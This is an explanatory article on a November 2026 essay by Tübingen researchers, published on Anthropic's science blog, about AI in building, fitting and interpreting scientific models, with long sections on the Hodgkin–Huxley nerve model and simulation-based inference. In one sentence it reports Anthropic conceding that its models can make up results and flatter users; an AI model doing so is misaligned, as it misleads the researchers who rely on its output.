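# "Teaching AI to Build Scientific Models": the Tübingen Researchers' Post on Anthropic's Blog, November 2026

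## The post, its authors and the three stages of modeling

*Teaching AI to build scientific models* is an essay about how far artificial intelligence has taken over the making of scientific models, the equations and computer programs that scientists use to reproduce what they measure and try to explain it. It was published on 6 November 2026 on the science blog of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. Its authors, Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, are machine learning researchers at the University of Tübingen, in southern Germany, and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, an AI research institute. They divide modeling into three stages: building a model, fitting its numbers to data, and interpreting the result. They judge that AI has gone furthest in fitting, has made a start on building, and has the most trouble with interpretation.

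The blog carries articles on particular results, practical guides for researchers and roundups of news from the field, and Anthropic invites outside scientists to contribute. Macke, Gedon and Wahl are outside contributors, but the page introduces them as grantees of AI for Science, an Anthropic program that gives researchers API credits, which let them use the company's models in their own programs for free. Anthropic also describes faster scientific progress as a core part of its mission, and it earns money when laboratories use its models. The essay's favorable claims about AI should therefore be read with some care. Its reservations deserve more trust because they do little for Anthropic's sales, although the company is fairly open about weaknesses itself. In its introduction to the blog, Anthropic concedes that models can make up results, flatter their users and get stuck on problems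 that a specialist would find trivial.

Macke holds the university's professorship for Machine Learning in Science and leads a group of the same name at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. The institute credits him with a key part in developing simulation-based inference, a family of methods that fit models by running them many times. His team wrote the first version of sbi, a free software package for these methods, in 2020; several laboratories around the world now maintain it, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *Empowering Scientific Discovery*. Gedon, a postdoctoral researcher with Macke since September 2024, helps maintain sbi and supervises Wahl, a doctoral student.

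The group has also worked on building models. With two scientists at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, the three authors developed ModelSMC, a system in which a language model writes and revises candidate models as computer code. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. So the authors make tools for fitting and building models, and also rank AI's progress in both. They know firsthand where such tools break down, and they have a stake in the tools' success.

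### What makes a model mechanistic

The essay is about mechanistic models, which are equations or programs whose parts stand for parts of the real system. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial that Macke co-wrote, uses the example of someone throwing a ball, always with the same force, while someone else measures how far it goes.

If the ball starts at ground level and neither wind nor air resistance matters, school physics gives the distance as

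d = v² sin(2θ) / g

where v is the speed of the throw, θ the angle above the horizontal and g the strength of gravity. The form of this equation is the model's structure. It expresses a view of what is going on, namely that the ball keeps its forward speed while gravity pulls it down at a steady rate. The numbers that go into the equation are its parameters, and someone has to set them, by measuring them directly or by working them out from data. In the tutorial's version the unknown parameter is the angle.

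A simulator is a program that takes parameters and produces artificial data. The ball simulator takes an angle, adds a random tailwind and a random measurement error, and returns a distance. Because of the random parts, two runs at the same angle give different distances, much as two real throws would.

A model's structure and its parameters can be wrong independently. If only the angle is wrong, the simulated ball lands in the wrong place, and a better angle fixes that. But if the object was really a frisbee, there may be no angle for which the simulator produces distances like the measured ones, because the equation doesn't account for gliding. Statisticians call this misspecification. Deistler and colleagues warn that it can severely damage the results of fitting. More fitting can't remove it, so someone has to change the structure.

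Someone who knows nothing about gravity could instead throw the ball at fifty different angles, plot the distances and draw a smooth curve through the points. This is a statistical curve fit, and it may predict the distance of the next throw on the same field just as well as the equation does. A neural network trained on the same throws does the same job with many more adjustable numbers, and it can follow far more complicated patterns than a hand-drawn curve. But no single number in either the curve or the network has to correspond to anything in the world, such as the pull of gravity.

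The difference matters when conditions change. Gravity on the Moon is about a sixth of Earth's, and replacing g in the mechanistic model shows that a 13-meter throw would go nearly 80 meters there. The curve has no g to replace, so it would have to be fitted again to another fifty throws made on the Moon. Much of what scientists want from a model is answers to "what would happen if" questions, and Deistler and colleagues list designing experiments and searching for causal relationships among the uses of simulators.

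*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an article for neuroscientists in The Transmitter, draws the same contrast at a larger scale. It describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, that learned from simulated orbits to predict the movements of planets but did not uncover the laws that govern them. Astronomers similarly predicted the sky for a thousand years with epicycles, circles that ride on other circles, but had no account of why planets move. For contrast, the article presents a classic mechanistic model, in which the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the electrical impulse of a nerve cell with four variables and a handful of parameters.

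For some purposes, a predictive model serves just as well as a mechanistic one. A fielder who wants to catch the ball needs to know where it will land and can do without the physics. A mechanistic model can also be wrong, because its parts may represent the real system badly or correspond to nothing real. Wahl and colleagues call simulators "only approximations of reality", whose quality depends on how well they capture the structure of the system. A mechanistic model offers definite claims about how something works, which further experiments can contradict.

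### From data back to parameters

A simulator calculates the distance from the angle. Scientists usually need to work in reverse, from a measurement to the parameter that produced it, and often more than one value fits. If the ball leaves the hand at 13 meters per second and lands 13 meters away, the windless equation gives an angle of either about 24.5 degrees, a flat throw, or about 65.5 degrees, a high lob. Wind makes a range of angles around each of these possible too, because a flatter throw with a strong tailwind can land in the same spot as a steeper one in still air.

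Bayesian inference, the branch of statistics on which the Tübingen group relies, handles this by giving every possible parameter value a probability. Three terms are needed. The prior, p(θ), is the probability of an angle before anyone has looked at the measurement; in the tutorial it is a bell curve that stops at 0 and 90 degrees, and one could base it on records of how people usually throw. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability of the measured distance x if the angle was θ. The posterior, p(θ | x), is the probability of the angle once the measurement has come in. Bayes' rule connects them:

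p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) × p(θ) / p(x)

In words, an angle gains credit if it was plausible to begin with and if it makes the observed distance likely. (For quantities such as angles and distances, which vary continuously, these are strictly probability densities, but the rule is the same.)

We can apply the rule to the two throws if we ignore the wind and assume that the flat throw and the high lob make a measurement of 13 meters equally likely. If people throw flat three times as often as they lob, the flat throw is three times as probable as the lob both before and after the measurement. A throw at 45 degrees would have gone about 17 meters, so unless the measuring error is large, the measurement practically rules out that angle, however popular it may be. But it doesn't distinguish between the two remaining angles, so the preference for the flat throw comes entirely from the prior. The resulting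 distribution therefore has two peaks, one around each angle, as Deistler and colleagues find for a distance of 13 meters. A method that returned only the most probable angle would have missed the lob.

The remaining term, p(x), is the probability of the data averaged over all the angles that the prior allows. It is the same for every angle, so it drops out of comparisons between angles. It matters in comparisons between models that differ in structure, where statisticians call it the model evidence.

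A patient person could calculate the likelihood for the ball with pen and paper. Many scientific simulators involve thousands of hidden random quantities, which make the likelihood infeasible to calculate even though the program is still easy to run. Simulation-based inference handles these cases by estimating the posterior from a large number of runs, without computing the likelihood.

### Building, fitting, interpreting

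The essay's three stages follow from these distinctions. Building a model means choosing its structure, such as whether to include wind and whether to treat the object as a ball or a frisbee. Fitting means finding the parameter values that agree with the data. Interpreting means working out what the fitted model reveals about the real system and which of the model's features the experiments support.

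A scientist normally goes through the stages in that order and repeats them when the fit is poor. The essay starts with fitting, under the heading "Splitting the bill, or how to constrain models", then covers building in "The bill, one level up" and interpretation in "Lost in translation". This order also runs from the stage where AI can do the most to the one where it can do the least.

Darth Sahara (2026), a Russian technology journalist, summarized the authors' assessment of each stage for the news site iXBT in *ИИ научился самостоятельно создавать научные модели*. The headline, which translates as "AI has learned to create scientific models on its own", is much bolder than the summary beneath it. The authors report real progress on fitting. Neural networks can now learn which parameter settings could have produced a given set of measurements, and they return a distribution of plausible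 settings, where older practice often looked for a single best one.

In the building stage, which has only begun, the work is done by an AI agent, a language model that plans, writes and runs code and acts on the results over many steps. The agent receives a description of the system and the experimental data, proposes several sets of equations, programs them, compares their output with the observations and revises them. The reasoning resembles that of fitting, which presumably explains the phrase "one level up" in the heading. Wahl and colleagues apply Bayes' rule with an entire program in place of the angle, and ask how probable each candidate program is given the data. Several groups have published such systems in the past two years. But Darth Sahara reports that these groups have tested their systems mostly on problems whose answers scientists already knew, and the authors see too little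 evidence so far that AI can explain phenomena that are new to everyone.

Interpretation is even harder to automate. It requires comparing rival explanations and judging which properties of a model reflect the system and which result only from how someone wrote the model down.

The stages themselves make this ranking plausible. In fitting, the computer can generate its own training data. Every simulated throw comes with the angle that caused it, so a network can train on as many solved examples as needed, and its output can be judged against a well-defined target, the posterior. The goal of building is less settled. Wahl and colleagues complain that most systems based on language models consist of prompts and hand-made procedures, with no explicit statement of what they are trying to compute. They supply such a statement themselves, but the space of possible programs is enormous, and nobody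 can list them all in advance. Interpretation has no solved examples to train on, because the question concerns the real system, and a simulator contains only what its makers put into it.

The ranking is also less neutral than it may look. Fitting is the stage on which Macke's group has worked longest, and an author from another field might have divided modeling differently, for instance by making the choice of experiments a separate stage. The three-part division is still useful because it keeps success at one stage from being mistaken for success at the next. A system may find excellent parameters for a model with the wrong structure, or write a structure that fits the data very well without showing that anything in nature corresponds to it.

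The essay's main thesis is that agreement between a model and the observations is not enough for a scientific discovery. Macke, Gedon and Wahl want AI to do more than quickly deliver an equation that fits. They want it to show which explanations survive testing, where uncertainty remains and which experiments would reduce it. To illustrate how much work building a model used to take, they open with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which Hodgkin and Huxley had to fit partly by hand.

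## The Hodgkin–Huxley nerve model

The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fiber. It suits the essay's three stages well because Hodgkin and Huxley went through all of them by hand at Cambridge.

Darth Sahara dates the model to 1951, while the paper presenting it appeared in 1952. Both dates are defensible. Hodgkin and Huxley had finished deriving their equations by March 1951, according to *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers* (Brown, 2022), but they still had to find out whether the equations would produce an action potential.

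### Measuring the currents

The fluid inside a nerve cell contains much more potassium than the fluid outside, and much less sodium. Both are present as ions, atoms with a positive electric charge. At rest, the inside of the cell is negative relative to the outside, by about 65 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) in the modern version of the model. During an action potential, the inside briefly becomes positive, then returns to its resting voltage.

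Hodgkin and Huxley recorded this reversal in 1939 by pushing an electrode down the inside of a squid's giant axon. This fiber triggers the squid's jet-propelled escape and can be more than a millimeter thick. The accepted theory predicted that the voltage would only reach about zero, but it rose to about +40 millivolts. In a memoir of this period, Huxley (2002) recalls that their full paper of 1945 offered four possible explanations, and that all four were wrong.

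An action potential is hard to study directly because a change in voltage lets ions through the membrane, and the current they carry changes the voltage further. So in 1948 Hodgkin and Huxley, at first with Bernard Katz, began to use a voltage clamp, a feedback circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and records the current. They could raise the voltage by 25 millivolts, keep it there, and watch the current develop over several milliseconds.

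This gave them the total current. To find out which ions carried it, they reduced the sodium in the seawater around the fiber, replacing it with choline, and compared the records. The difference let them calculate the sodium and potassium currents separately. Brown points out that they were lucky in their animal, since the squid axon has only two currents that respond to voltage, and the method would not have worked with a third.

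Hodgkin and Huxley did most of these experiments in Plymouth in the summer of 1949. Brown counts 41 numbered axons in the papers, of which only 19 seem to have supplied data. When the squid season ended, the two went back to Cambridge and worked with the data they had.

### The membrane equation

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, treat the membrane as an electrical circuit with four paths side by side. In today's sign convention, where current out of the cell counts as positive, their equation is

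I = C dV/dt + gK n⁴ (V − EK) + gNa m³h (V − ENa) + gL (V − EL)

The first term on the right is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor. The other three are the currents that potassium, sodium and a mixture of other ions carry through the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley called the last of these the leakage current.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Brown's modern version |
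|---|---|---|
| I | total current through each square centimeter of membrane | varies |
| V | voltage inside the cell relative to the outside | varies; −65 mV at rest |
| t | time | varies |
| C | capacitance, the charge stored per volt | 1 µF/cm² |
| gK, gNa | highest possible conductance for potassium and for sodium | 36 and 120 mS/cm² |
| gL | conductance of the leak, which stays constant | 0.3 mS/cm² |
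| EK, ENa, EL | voltage at which each current stops | −77, +50 and −54.4 mV |
| n, m, h | numbers between 0 and 1 that set how far each path is open | vary |

Each of the three ion currents follows Ohm's law, so it equals its conductance, a measure of how easily the current flows, times a driving force. The driving force is the difference between the present voltage and the voltage at which that ion has no net tendency to move. At rest, this difference is 12 millivolts for potassium and 115 millivolts for sodium, so sodium would pour in if the membrane were more permeable to it.

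What makes the equation more than a circuit diagram is the behavior of n, m and h. Each one changes according to the same kind of rule, which for n is

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

Here α is the rate at which closed gates open, and β is the rate at which open gates close. Both depend only on the voltage at that instant. If the voltage stays fixed, n moves toward α/(α + β), and the time constant τ = 1/(α + β) sets how quickly.

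With Brown's constants and rate formulas, the resting values are about 0.32 for n, 0.05 for m and 0.60 for h. At these values, potassium carries 4.4 microamperes per square centimeter out of the cell, while sodium carries 1.2 in and the leak 3.2. The three currents cancel, so the voltage holds steady. The effect of a small enough shock dies away. But if a shock raises the voltage past a threshold, m rises fast and sodium rushes in, which raises the voltage and m further. The pulse ends because h falls, shutting off the sodium, and n rises, letting more potassium out, both more slowly than m rises.

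The table lists seven fixed numbers, and the six rate formulas contain about fourteen more. The model is compact for what it does, but Hodgkin and Huxley had to set quite a few numbers.

### Why a fourth power

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the exponent on n to fit the shape of their potassium records. When they suddenly raised the voltage, the potassium conductance rose after a delay, but it began to fall as soon as they returned the voltage to rest.

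A single process that obeys the rule for n cannot do this. If it starts from zero, it rises as 1 − exp(−t/τ), which is steepest at the very beginning. Raising that expression to a power holds back the start much more than the end:

| Time since the step | 1 − exp(−t/τ) | Fourth power | Sixth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| τ | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 2τ | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
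| 3τ | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

After half a time constant, the simple curve has covered 39 percent of the distance and its fourth power only 2 percent. The fall has no such delay, because a falling n follows exp(−t/τ), and the fourth power of that is exp(−4t/τ), which is also an exponential but four times as fast. So one exponent accounts for both the slow start and the prompt fall. Hodgkin and Huxley introduced it as a convenience, since describing the conductance directly would have taken a third- or fourth-order differential equation.

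The voltage clamp also made the fitting manageable. At a fixed voltage, α and β are constant, so n can be calculated from an exact formula without simulation. In one fiber, Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the potassium curve at twelve voltage steps, from 6 to 109 millivolts, and chose the best-fitting time constant for each. From the time constant and final height of each curve, they calculated α and β for that voltage. They then pooled the results from several fibers, corrected them for temperature, and looked for simple formulas that fit the points. For sodium, they plotted the larger responses on double logarithmic paper and compared them with a family of theoretical curves.

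The match was good but not perfect, because the real potassium conductance began to rise after a longer delay than n⁴ does. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that a fifth or sixth power might have fit better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

### Three weeks at the calculator

Up to this point, Hodgkin and Huxley had equations for a membrane held at a fixed voltage. In a living nerve the voltage changes, the rates change with it, and no exact formula for the voltage exists. Someone has to calculate it in tiny steps, updating n, m, h and the currents each time.

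Hodgkin and Huxley had meant to use EDSAC, the university's computer, but it was going to be out of action for six months for repairs. Huxley instead used a Brunsviga, a mechanical calculator on which he set levers for each number, pulled a handle and wrote down the answer. The time steps were as short as a hundredth of a millisecond, and he kept the voltage to the nearest microvolt. An error in one step would have spread to all later ones, so the method included checks. Brown cites an estimate of a million individual calculations.

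Huxley took perhaps eight hours to calculate an action potential that happens everywhere along the fiber at once. One that travels took him three weeks, because the equation includes its speed, which he did not know in advance. He had to guess the speed and start calculating. If the guess was too low or too high, the calculated voltage went toward plus or minus infinity, and he started again with a better guess. At the right speed, the voltage returned to its resting value.

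Huxley spent these three weeks running the simulator to obtain a single traveling pulse, with the model's parameters already set. Fitting a model by running it thousands of times was therefore infeasible in 1951. "Teaching AI to Build Scientific Models" suggests that AI could do comparable work in a few hours, as Darth Sahara reports.

The calculated pulse traveled at 18.8 meters per second, about 11 percent slower than the 21.2 measured in the fiber whose dimensions and electrical properties Huxley used in the calculation. The model also reproduced the height and general shape of the pulse, and the short period afterward in which a nerve will not fire again. The calculated threshold was about 6 millivolts, compared with about 8 in the experiment.

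These agreements are stronger evidence for the model than the quality of the original fits, because Hodgkin and Huxley took every number from voltage clamp records and adjusted none of them to match the action potential. A smooth curve drawn through the clamp data could not have predicted the speed of a pulse.

The model also made errors. Its calculated peaks were too sharp, which Hodgkin and Huxley traced to the missing delay in the potassium conductance. It also overestimated the exchange of potassium ions across the membrane with each pulse, which they could not satisfactorily explain. The journal's reviewers could hardly have repeated Huxley's arithmetic. Brown credits the American biophysicist Kenneth Cole with the first independent check, on a computer, in 1955.

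### Four particles and four subunits

Hodgkin and Huxley suggested a possible physical meaning for the exponent. Perhaps potassium can cross at a given spot only while four similar charged particles are all in the right position within the membrane. If each particle is in position with probability n, independently of the others, all four are in position with probability n⁴. This explains the hesitation, because the path stays closed until the last particle arrives, and the prompt fall, because the path closes as soon as any one leaves. For sodium, they imagined three activating particles, which give m³, and one blocking particle, which is out of the way with probability h.

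According to Darth Sahara's summary of the essay, decades after this guess a related potassium channel turned out to consist of four identical protein parts around a central pore. An ion channel is a protein that forms a passage through the membrane. The 1952 paper doesn't assume that such channels exist, and it leaves open whether some kind of carrier takes the sodium across. Brown describes voltage-gated channels as having four subunits, each with a voltage sensor. The sensor's positive charges shift when the voltage changes, which helps open the gate.

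The details of this story don't support the conclusion that a good enough fit can reveal the parts of a molecule.

Four was not the exponent that fitted best. Hodgkin and Huxley already expected five or six to fit better. In 1960 Cole and his colleague John Moore examined the delay when the membrane starts from a more negative voltage, and Brown reports that the 25th power improves the fit for those conditions. Nothing in the structure of the channel corresponds to 25 particles. A computer program told to find the exponent with the smallest error would have chosen one higher than four. Penalizing the number of parameters would not have prevented this, since n⁶ has as many adjustable numbers as n⁴. Brown thinks the slow arithmetic on the Brunsviga may have been a blessing, because it discouraged Hodgkin and Huxley from refining the model further. If so, it is part of the reason their exponent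 matches the structure of the channel.

The sodium channel is the other difficulty. It also has four subunits, in Brown's description, so the reasoning that works for potassium would predict m⁴, but the model has m³. Brown appears to get back to four by also counting the blocking particle. But then the four are identical openers in the potassium channel, and three openers plus a blocker in the sodium channel. With a rule that flexible, many other results would also have counted as a match. Hodgkin and Huxley treated the numbers as tentative, and earlier in the same paper they consider six singly charged molecules at each sodium site.

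The six came from a separate and better argument. Sodium conductance rose steeply with voltage, by a factor of about 2.7 for every 4 millivolts. If a single elementary charge can sit on either side of the membrane, it takes about 25 millivolts to change the odds between the two sides by that factor. Roughly six charges therefore have to move together, however they are divided among particles. Hodgkin and Huxley found it hard to avoid concluding that some strongly charged component of the membrane moves when the voltage changes.

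If that conclusion was right, the moving charges would themselves produce a current that Hodgkin and Huxley could look for. They saw no sign of it in their records and reasoned that it could be at most a few percent of the sodium current. Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla measured it in 1973. The idea that several charged parts must shift before a channel opens has held up well. Its support came from the physics of charge and later experiments, and much less from the number four.

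### What Hodgkin and Huxley claimed

In their 1952 paper, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind. They had no doubt that equations of a very different form could have described the voltage-clamp data equally well, and thought such equations would probably have predicted the nerve's behavior just as successfully.

They had good reason to be careful, because between 1946 and 1948 Huxley had computed action potentials by hand from theories that turned out to be wrong. In most of these theories, a fat-soluble carrier molecule picks up sodium ions on one side of the membrane and releases them on the other. One of the computed pulses looked much like a real one, except that its peak was too low, and it traveled at 18.4 meters per second. That speed is not strictly comparable with the later 18.8, because Huxley calculated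 it from assumed properties of the fiber instead of measured ones. Still, nobody could have told from the speed which account of sodium was wrong.

Huxley also describes how he and Hodgkin adjusted the carrier model to the currents measured in their first voltage clamp experiments. They obtained a good imitation of an action potential, which they published in 1949, even though the model had no inactivation, the process by which the sodium current shuts itself off. Their next experiments showed that inactivation does occur.

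The carrier hypothesis failed for a different reason. Empty carriers were supposed to have a negative charge, so a rise in voltage should first have pulled them from the outer face of the membrane to the inner one, producing a large outward current before any sodium came in. The recordings showed no such current. Huxley concluded that a simulation with plausible results "is not evidence that the theory is correct", and this is at least as true of models written by a machine.

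This makes it harder to classify Hodgkin and Huxley's model. The Transmitter's article treats it as a classic mechanistic model. Brown thinks they wanted a mechanism for the changes in permeability, failed to find it, and settled for a mathematical description, which still bothered Hodgkin decades later. Each view is right about a different part of the equation. The capacitance and the separate sodium and potassium currents represent things that Hodgkin and Huxley could measure or manipulate. The variables n, m and h were closer to curve fitting, although the physical interpretation attached to them later turned out to be partly true.

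Hodgkin and Huxley claimed only that fairly simple changes in permeability, driven by the voltage, are enough to explain how the nerve behaves. That claim has lasted, and others soon extended the same form of equation to frog nerve and to the heartbeat. But the squid equations cannot reproduce the slow, steady firing that some nerve cells are capable of, so in 1971 John Connor and Charles Stevens had to add another potassium current to model one such cell in a sea slug.

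## Fitting parameters by simulation

The essay on Anthropic's blog compares fitting to splitting a bill. Suppose three friends, Ana, Ben and Cleo, have a restaurant bill that shows only the total, 60 euros. Each ate one dish, and dishes cost 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 euros. The total is the data, the three prices are the parameters, and the simulator just adds them up.

If nobody remembers who ate what, it is reasonable to start with a prior in which all 125 combinations of prices are equally probable. Only 19 of them add up to 60, such as 20 euros each, or 10 for Ana, 20 for Ben and 30 for Cleo. The likelihood is 1 for those 19 and 0 for the rest, so each of the 19 has a posterior probability of about 5 percent.

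| Price of Ana's dish | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 euros | 20% | 16% |
| 15 euros | 20% | 21% |
| 20 euros | 20% | 26% |
| 25 euros | 20% | 21% |
| 30 euros | 20% | 16% |

The total rules out 85 percent of the combinations, but Ana's own price is almost as uncertain as before. The friends have learned how the prices are related, since a more expensive dish for Ana means cheaper ones for the others. Remembering what someone ordered would narrow the combinations further, but a faster computer wouldn't. If Ana is sure that she had the 10-euro soup, three combinations remain. Many scientific models likewise have a wide range of settings that fit the same data.

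### Why the likelihood is out of reach

The friends can check every combination because the menu is short and addition involves no chance. Most scientific simulators do involve chance.

The Hodgkin–Huxley equations of 1952 contain no randomness, but real nerve cells don't respond identically each time, so modern versions often add noise at every time step. To find the probability of a particular recording under given parameter values, one has to add up the probabilities of all the sequences of random disturbances that could have led to it:

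p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x, z | θ) dz

Here z stands for everything random and unobserved inside the simulator. For the thrown ball, z is a single number, the wind. But if the noise could take two values at each of a thousand time steps, z could be any of more than 10³⁰⁰ sequences. Some simple models have a mathematical shortcut for this sum, but most mechanistic models don't, because their makers wrote them to reflect biology or physics without considering the statistics.

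Researchers also tend to compare features of a recording, such as the number of spikes (action potentials), instead of the full voltage trace. This makes the likelihood even harder to compute, because infinitely many traces contain exactly five spikes, and the likelihood of "five spikes" has to account for all of them.

An older method, approximate Bayesian computation, needs only simulator runs. It draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator, and keeps the parameters whose output is close enough to the real data. For the bill, this means guessing prices at random and keeping the guesses that add up to 60, about 15 in every 100. With continuous measurements no run matches exactly, so the user has to choose a tolerance. A loose tolerance makes the answer less precise, but a strict one rejects nearly every run. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features. With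 seven independent features, if one run in ten comes close enough on each, only one in ten million comes close enough on all of them.

### Training a network on simulated answers

Neural posterior estimation also needs only simulator runs, but it learns from all of them, including those that don't resemble the data. Deistler and colleagues recommend starting with it by default. The usual reference for it is a 2016 paper by George Papamakarios and Iain Murray.

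A researcher begins by drawing many parameter settings from the prior. For a nerve cell, this might mean picking the density of each type of ion channel at random within a plausible range. A prior that is too narrow can exclude the true values, and with one that is too wide, most simulations produce cells that behave like no real cell. A flat prior also favors larger values. If a conductance can lie anywhere from 1 to 100, a flat prior puts 91 percent of the probability above 10, while a prior that is flat on a logarithmic scale puts half of it there.

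Next, the researcher runs the simulator once for each setting. The result is a long list of pairs, each with a parameter setting θ and the artificial data x it produced. The runs don't depend on one another, so a computing cluster can do thousands at the same time.

The third step is to train a neural network on the pairs. The network takes data as input and outputs a probability distribution over parameters, written q(θ | x). A simple version outputs the mean and width of a bell curve. A bell curve can't represent the two separate peaks in the ball example, so researchers often use a normalizing flow, a network that bends and stretches a simple distribution into a more complicated one through reversible steps. For long recordings or images, another network can learn which features to extract as input to the flow.

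Finally, the researcher feeds in the real data, and the network returns an approximate posterior. In the ball example, Deistler and colleagues needed 1,000 simulated throws, and the same network then returned posteriors for measured distances of 13, 15 and 16 meters.

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, φ, to make this loss as small as possible:

L(φ) = E[ −log q(θ | x) ]

The E stands for the average over simulated pairs. For each pair, the network takes the data as input, and the penalty depends on how much probability it assigns to the parameters that produced them. The penalty is small when that probability is high and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

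The 13-meter throws help show why this should give the posterior. There are three flat throws for every lob. The distance is the same for both, so the network has to give the same answer each time.

| Probability the network gives to a flat throw | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |

The loss is lowest when the network's probability equals the real proportion. If three throws in four are flat, a network that is nearly certain of a flat throw has a low loss on those three, but its large loss on the lob more than cancels the gain.

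The same holds in general. The loss can be split into two parts:

L(φ) = E[ KL( p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x) ) ] + constant

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. Training can't change the constant, which reflects the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect posterior. So the loss is lowest when the network outputs the true posterior for every x that the simulator produces.

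Researchers don't have to calculate a likelihood or apply Bayes' rule. The prior is reflected in how often each parameter setting appears in the list, and the likelihood in how often a setting produces data of a given kind. The guarantee assumes unlimited simulations and a network flexible enough to represent the posterior, but real applications have neither.

Some related methods train a network to approximate the likelihood instead. The researcher then needs Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly through the possible parameter values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. This sampling takes seconds or minutes for every new dataset, and it can fail even if the network is good. These methods suit experiments with many repeated trials, because the researcher can train the network on single trials and multiply the trials' likelihoods.

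### Paying once for many answers

Almost all of the computation in neural posterior estimation happens before anyone looks at real data. Researchers call this amortization, after the accounting term for spreading a one-time cost over many uses. According to Darth Sahara's summary of the essay, the Hodgkin–Huxley model may need about 100,000 simulations and more complex systems need millions, but afterward the network can estimate the parameters for a new experiment in seconds. Deistler and colleagues say a trained network of this kind takes milliseconds.

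At Huxley's pace of about eight hours per run, 100,000 runs would have taken 91 years without a break.

The figures in the essay are rough guides at best. Deistler and colleagues collected 106 published uses of simulation-based inference and found no significant correlation between the number of parameters and the number of simulations. Most successful uses needed at least a few thousand simulations, but one model of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, had 18 parameters and used only 500 simulations.

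Amortization is useful when there are many similar datasets to fit. Macke's group gave an example in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2020), which showed that the approach could handle realistic models in neuroscience. A public database contains 350 models of one type of potassium channel, and the group wanted to describe all of them with a single flexible model that has eight parameters. They ran a million simulations of voltage clamp experiments, which took about 1,000 hours of processor time, and training the network took another 150 hours. The network then returned each posterior in less than 10 milliseconds and processed the whole database in a few seconds. The simulations and training averaged a little over three hours of processor time per channel, but they would have been very inefficient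 for fitting just one.

### From a retinal cell to the Hodgkin–Huxley model

A fast method is of little use if its posteriors are wrong, and for most simulators nobody knows the correct posterior. Gonçalves and colleagues therefore started with a model of a retinal cell simple enough that its likelihood can be calculated. The network's posterior closely matched a reference posterior computed with Markov chain Monte Carlo, and it was much more accurate than the posterior from approximate Bayesian computation.

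They then turned to a Hodgkin–Huxley model with noise and eight unknown parameters. They applied a steady pulse of current to the simulated cell and gave the network seven features of the response, including the number of spikes and the average resting voltage. In a test on simulated data, where the true parameters were known, these features constrained some parameters, such as the potassium conductance, much more tightly than others, such as the time constant that governs how the cell adapts.

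The choice of features had a large effect. When the network was given only the number of spikes, it found parameters that produced the right number at the wrong times. The posterior was narrower with four features and narrowest with all seven, because each extra feature helped rule out parameter values.

The group also applied the method to eight recordings of real nerve cells from the public Allen Cell Types database. Simulations with the inferred parameters closely resembled each recording. In a separate comparison, a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of parameter settings by selecting and varying the best ones, matched the features of a target recording just as well. But its solutions clustered in small parts of the posterior, so someone relying on it would have been far too sure about the parameters.

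### Getting by with fewer simulations

A million runs are practical if each takes a few seconds, but some simulators take hours per run. Much of the recent work is therefore on learning more from fewer runs.

One approach is to give up amortization. Sequential methods run a first batch of simulations, obtain a rough posterior for one dataset, and draw the next batch only from parameters that still look plausible. This can reduce the number of simulations tenfold or more, but the resulting network works only for that dataset. Testing the procedure on hundreds of artificial datasets also takes too much computation, since each would need its own series of rounds. If the first batch is too small, later batches can sample the wrong region of parameter space, and the method may never recover.

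Guillot (2026), in *Simulation-based inference for neutron star pulse profile modeling*, tested a sequential method on a problem that already has a trusted one. Astronomers estimate a neutron star's mass and radius from how its X-ray brightness changes as hot spots on its surface rotate in and out of view. The usual method, nested sampling, evaluates the likelihood many times. On artificial data from two fairly simple models, the sequential method recovered the true values, gave posteriors consistent with those from nested sampling, and ran 33 to 242 times faster. The comparison is convincing on accuracy because nested sampling provides an independent check. It doesn't cover real stars, whose hot spots may not be the circles of uniform temperature that both models assume.

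Another approach is to skip the training. In *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models*, Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues (2025) use TabPFN, a network that other researchers had already trained on huge numbers of artificial tables to predict one column from the others. Gedon and Macke supervised the work.

The user gives TabPFN a table in which each row holds the parameters and output of one simulation. The last row contains the real data, with the parameter to be estimated left blank, and TabPFN fills the blank with a probability distribution. TabPFN is not specialized for nerve cells or Bayesian inference, and its weights stay fixed.

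TabPFN can fill in only one number at a time, so Vetter and colleagues predict the parameters one after another:

p(θ | x) ≈ q(θ₁ | x) × q(θ₂ | θ₁, x) × q(θ₃ | θ₁, θ₂, x) × …

For the bill, this means drawing a price for Ana given the total, then one for Ben given the total and Ana's price. Those two prices and the total determine Cleo's. If each price were instead predicted from the total alone, the three would add up to 60 only about 17 percent of the time, even if each friend's distribution were exactly right, as in the table above. That is barely better than the 15 percent for guesses from the prior.

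On a set of standard test problems with known posteriors, TabPFN did much better than trained networks on most tasks when only 100 simulations were available. With 1,000 or 10,000 simulations, the methods performed about equally well, though trained networks did better on some tasks.

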